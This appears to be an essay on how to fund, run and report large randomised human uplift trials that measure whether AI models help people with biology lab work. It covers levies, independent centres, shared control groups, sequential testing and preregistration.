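The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how researchers can protect a study that industry helps to fund. An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using a public source of random numbers that nobody could rig, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. But an advisory board had to authorise publication, and two of its ten members represented funders. The board did authorise it. A contract that guarantees publication would be safer. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that such contracts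 are possible, although researchers who depend on a developer may have little leverage to demand one.

### A levy

American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. Critics object that the agency now depends on the companies it regulates, and that it negotiates review deadlines with them each time Congress renews the scheme. The fees pay for reviewing evidence from trials that each company still runs itself.

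An AI levy could pay for the trials themselves. If developers had combined annual revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for about three trials with 680 people per arm. A developer would owe the same amount whatever the trials found and could not save money by making them smaller, though it could still lobby for a wide margin.

Fee-funded programmes are also fragile. The EPA's chemical fees, for example, received only a short extension. A levy for AI trials would ideally run for several years at a time, so that nobody could end a trial by letting its funding lapse.

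In the EU, a shared trial might be easier to defend than requiring each company to run its own. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that EU law requires regulators to match their demands to their aims, so evaluations should be informative without burdening developers excessively. If six companies share the cost of a trial, it may be proportionate to require a margin that would seem excessive for one company paying alone.

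### Government institutes and independent centres

A government institute could run trials without needing developers as customers, but it would still answer to others in government. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, does part of the testing. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence.

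The government has also kept its testing standards private. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the metrics. The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but an attacker would gain little from knowing the margin, for example that a government tolerates a doubling but not a tripling. Outsiders need that number to judge whether a study was large enough.

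Governments have so far given more guidance on cheaper tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on existing automated evaluations, because new evaluators will probably start with those.

Institutes also depend on developers for access before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short for a human trial of any size. Evaluators who wait for the public version have to deal with its safeguards, and query limits can leave them with too little data for a significant result.

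An independent centre would have to solve the same access problem and would also need an income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by developers or vendors that developers choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. If that body assigned evaluators to developers, an evaluator would not have to please a developer to get its next contract.

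The table gives the likeliest form of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who sets the margin | Who sees the data | What could bias the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fund | Researchers, within the fund's call for proposals | Researchers, and the public if the grant protects publication | Funders choose the topics and the grantees |
| Levy paid to a regulator | Regulator | Regulator and the researchers it hires | Reliance on industry money, pressure for quick decisions |
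| Government institute | Institute or its ministry | Government, and often the developer | Political pressure, reliance on developers for access |
| Independent centre | Centre, unless its funder does | Centre, and the public if the contract protects publication | Need for the next contract |

The four could divide the work. For example, a levy could fund an independent centre to run a trial against a margin that a regulator had already published.

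Forecasters could help the regulator choose that margin by linking it to the harm people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift, in a future repeat of the laboratory trial, to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If every doubling of uplift multiplies that likelihood by the same factor, the factor is about 1.35. A regulator unwilling to accept a 35% rise would then need a margin below 2. The forecasts are educated guesses, and they may be inaccurate even though they moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

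### Righetti's proposal: two trials a year

Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial, proposed in his February 2026 essay for METR that large trials be run perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, with each covering several models. He thinks a trial for every release is unrealistic because developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would test whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do.

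He thinks good staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can run operations. If he is right, a fund that pays for one project at a time is a poor way to build capacity, because a team that has learned to run a trial may break up when the grant ends. A centre with a steady income could keep its laboratory, procedures and staff. Righetti suggests that developers could pool contributions or that government institutes could run the trials.

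He also says that most costs are fixed, and that once researchers have recruited participants, it is easy to let them use another model. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can choose among all the models, as in the laboratory trial. Such a trial is good at ruling out uplift. If people with access to every leading model do less than twice as well as the control arm, probably none of the models doubles success by itself, unless participants chose badly among them. But if the trial finds uplift, it doesn't show whose model caused it. Finding that out takes a separate arm for each model, and therefore more participants.

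Righetti's plan applies only where developers can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes releases that nobody can undo, such as open weights, and cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since recent classifiers probably took months of engineering. A developer without safeguards ready could reverse a release only by withdrawing the model.

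With a trial starting every six months, results for a model that just missed one could take almost 14 months, about as long as many models stay in use. The model would wait six months for the next trial to begin, and the laboratory trial's results came out almost eight months after its first session. Giving regulators confidential results as soon as the laboratory work ended would save several months.

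### One control group for several models

Suppose three developers each want to rule out that their model doubles a 5% success rate, with 90% power and a one-sided error rate of 5%. Each needs about 680 people with access to its model and 680 without. The three control groups would do the same thing, so the developers could share one.

A shared control group should be larger than the other arms, because every comparison relies on it. The uncertainty in each comparison is roughly proportional to

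1/a + 1/b

where *a* is the number of people with a given model and *b* is the number in the control group. With *k* models, the total is smallest when *b* is √k times *a*. If a separate trial needs *n* people per arm, the shared trial then needs

N = (n/2) × (1 + √k)²

| Design for three models | People with each model | People without a model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate trials | 680 | 3 × 680 | 4,080 |
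| Shared control, equal arms | 680 | 680 | 2,720 |
| Shared control, larger control arm | about 540 | about 930 | about 2,540 |

Sharing reduces the number of participants needed by about 1,540, or 38%. At the laboratory trial's average cost per participant, this would cut the cost from about $51 million to $31 million. The saving would be smaller if most costs are fixed, although running three separate trials would also mean paying those fixed costs three times.

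The drawback is that if the shared control group happens to do unusually well, all three models look safer than they are. Suppose two of the models really do double the success rate, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. In separate trials, the chance that both pass is 0.25%. With a shared control group and equal arms, it is about 2%. A regulator worried about several dangerous models passing at once could use some of the savings to enlarge the control group.

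### Stopping early and recruiting continuously

Researchers can also use fewer participants by stopping a study once the answer is clear. A sequential test lets them do this because it accounts for repeated checks of the results. They can't repeat an ordinary test after every few results and stop when they like the answer, because each check adds another chance of a false pass.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential probability ratio test for repeated attempts by a model without human participants. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds 1% of the time or only 0.1%. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 0.1% than at 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator declares the dangerous 1% rate excluded when the ratio reaches 20 and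 gives up if it falls below 0.1.

If a model's true success rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio will reach 20 in at most one test in 20, however often the evaluator checks it. With no successes, the test ends after 332 attempts. One success cancels the evidence from about 254 failures, but the test can continue. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes roughly 410 attempts on average, and the model passes about 96% of the time. A fixed test with similar power takes about 630 attempts. The sequential test therefore needs around 35% fewer, close to the maximum reduction of 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report.

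Early stopping would probably save less in human trials. It helps only if participants join in stages. In the laboratory trial, everyone started together, so most of the money had been spent by the time the trial could have been stopped.

Righetti mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting as new models appear. They also don't have to guess the success rate in advance, a guess that went wrong in the laboratory trial. Instead, they can plan for a set number of events, as the heart trials of diabetes drugs did. If the model gives no uplift and success is rare, ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 70 successes across both arms, and the laboratory trial had nine. A continuous trial could keep recruiting until it had 70, with nobody on the research team knowing which arm the successes came from.

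New models need new control participants, though. A practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues that even the same group of people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to language models. If researchers compared this year's AI arm with last year's control arm, they would confuse the effect of a better model with the effect of users' greater experience.

### Graded outcomes and pooled results

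A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what participants did, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach later steps. People with AI also finished the cell growth task about six days sooner.

Graded outcomes can save a great many participants. Suppose a trial must detect a doubling of the *odds* of success, with the usual error rates. If the only outcome is finishing, and about 5% finish, it needs about 750 people per arm. If it instead records which of five stages each person reached, and the stages are equally common, it needs about 110. The standard formula for this is

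n = 6(zα + zβ)² ÷ [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)]

where OR is the odds ratio and the *p*s are the shares of people who end at each stage.

The formula assumes that the model improves the odds by the same factor at every stage. The laboratory trial gives a reason to doubt this, because the AI arm was ahead at every step except finishing the DNA assembly task. A model might help a lot with the early steps but not with the last one. A trial that relied on graded outcomes would then detect uplift that never leads to a virus. Such a trial would also miss real uplift from a model that helped only at the last step. Graded outcomes are therefore better as an early warning than as a replacement for the final result.

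Small studies can also be pooled. Three trials with 227 people per arm contain about as much information as one with 680 per arm, if they use the same task and similar participants. Asthma drug makers agreed on common methods before their trials for this reason, but uplift researchers mostly design their own tasks. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a shared library of tasks would bring "huge economies of scale" and suggested that several organisations could contribute to it. However, if the studies test different models, the pooled result is an average across them, and one dangerous model could go unnoticed among several harmless ones.

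### Hazards, ageing results and scarce experts

Larger trials teach potentially dangerous skills to more people. Hong and colleagues reduced the danger by choosing tasks that don't fit together biologically, so completing them all would not have produced anything harmful, but participants still practised skills that an attacker would need. Studies in which people plan an attack are harder to make safe because the plan itself is dangerous. Shared controls and early stopping reduce these risks as well as the cost. An advisory board could also decide which details only vetted readers should see.

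Results also go out of date as new models are released, and repeating a human trial on the next model requires new participants, whereas a benchmark can simply be rerun. One practitioner suggested using AI agents in place of people in pilot studies, to find badly designed tasks before the human trial begins. That could prevent some expensive failures, but these pilots can't measure how much a novice would learn from a model.

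Experts are the hardest participants to recruit, and no funding scheme can create more of them. One practitioner studying legal work used law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Nobody can recruit real attackers. If only about a hundred suitable virologists will take part, a trial with 680 per arm is impossible. Researchers could have each expert do several tasks in random order, some with a model and some without, so that experts serve as their own controls. This yields more data per expert, but what experts learn from the model may affect their work on later tasks without it.

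### Reporting rules that would expose low power

Whoever pays, readers must be able to tell a small study from an adequate one. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their planned main outcome and analysis before they see the results, so readers can spot later changes, such as the lower threshold for virus production that Hong and colleagues adopted after the trial but before they knew who had been in which arm.

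The people who run these studies give surprisingly little attention to statistical power. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts in mid-2025 and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. They sorted the problems practitioners raised into three kinds: whether a study measures the right thing, whether the model caused the effect, and whether the result applies elsewhere. They left out a fourth standard kind, statistical problems such as low power, because practitioners were concerned about other things. Yet the studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. The practitioners may have been right that a badly chosen task is worse than a small sample, but a study can have both problems.

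Several groups have proposed standards. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers human uplift studies and benchmarks, from design to documentation. It is partly for developers with duties under the EU's AI Act, so regulators could use it to decide what counts as a sound study. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), which proposes an EU standards body, includes sample size and statistical power among the things evaluators should specify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points uplift researchers to the trial registries and reporting checklists that medicine already uses.

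*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results, in which researchers name the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the comparison group and the period. They also state that any wider claim needs more evidence. The template would be more useful for release decisions if it also included the margin. A company that had to write "we could not exclude a threefold rise, and our margin was a doubling" would find it hard to call the result reassuring.

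The guidelines also rank studies by how far outsiders can check them, from disclosing methods, through sharing data and independent verification, to replication by others. Public sharing may be unsafe for weapons research, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes keep a secure registry, with independent experts reviewing each design before data collection starts. They also suggest that researchers report results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, which would have moved OpenAI's disputed footnote into its main findings.

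A registry would be most useful if it listed every study at its start, including those whose results stay secret. Reviewers could then ask for a larger sample while there was still time to recruit one, and they would notice if a developer ran two trials and left out the one that found uplift.
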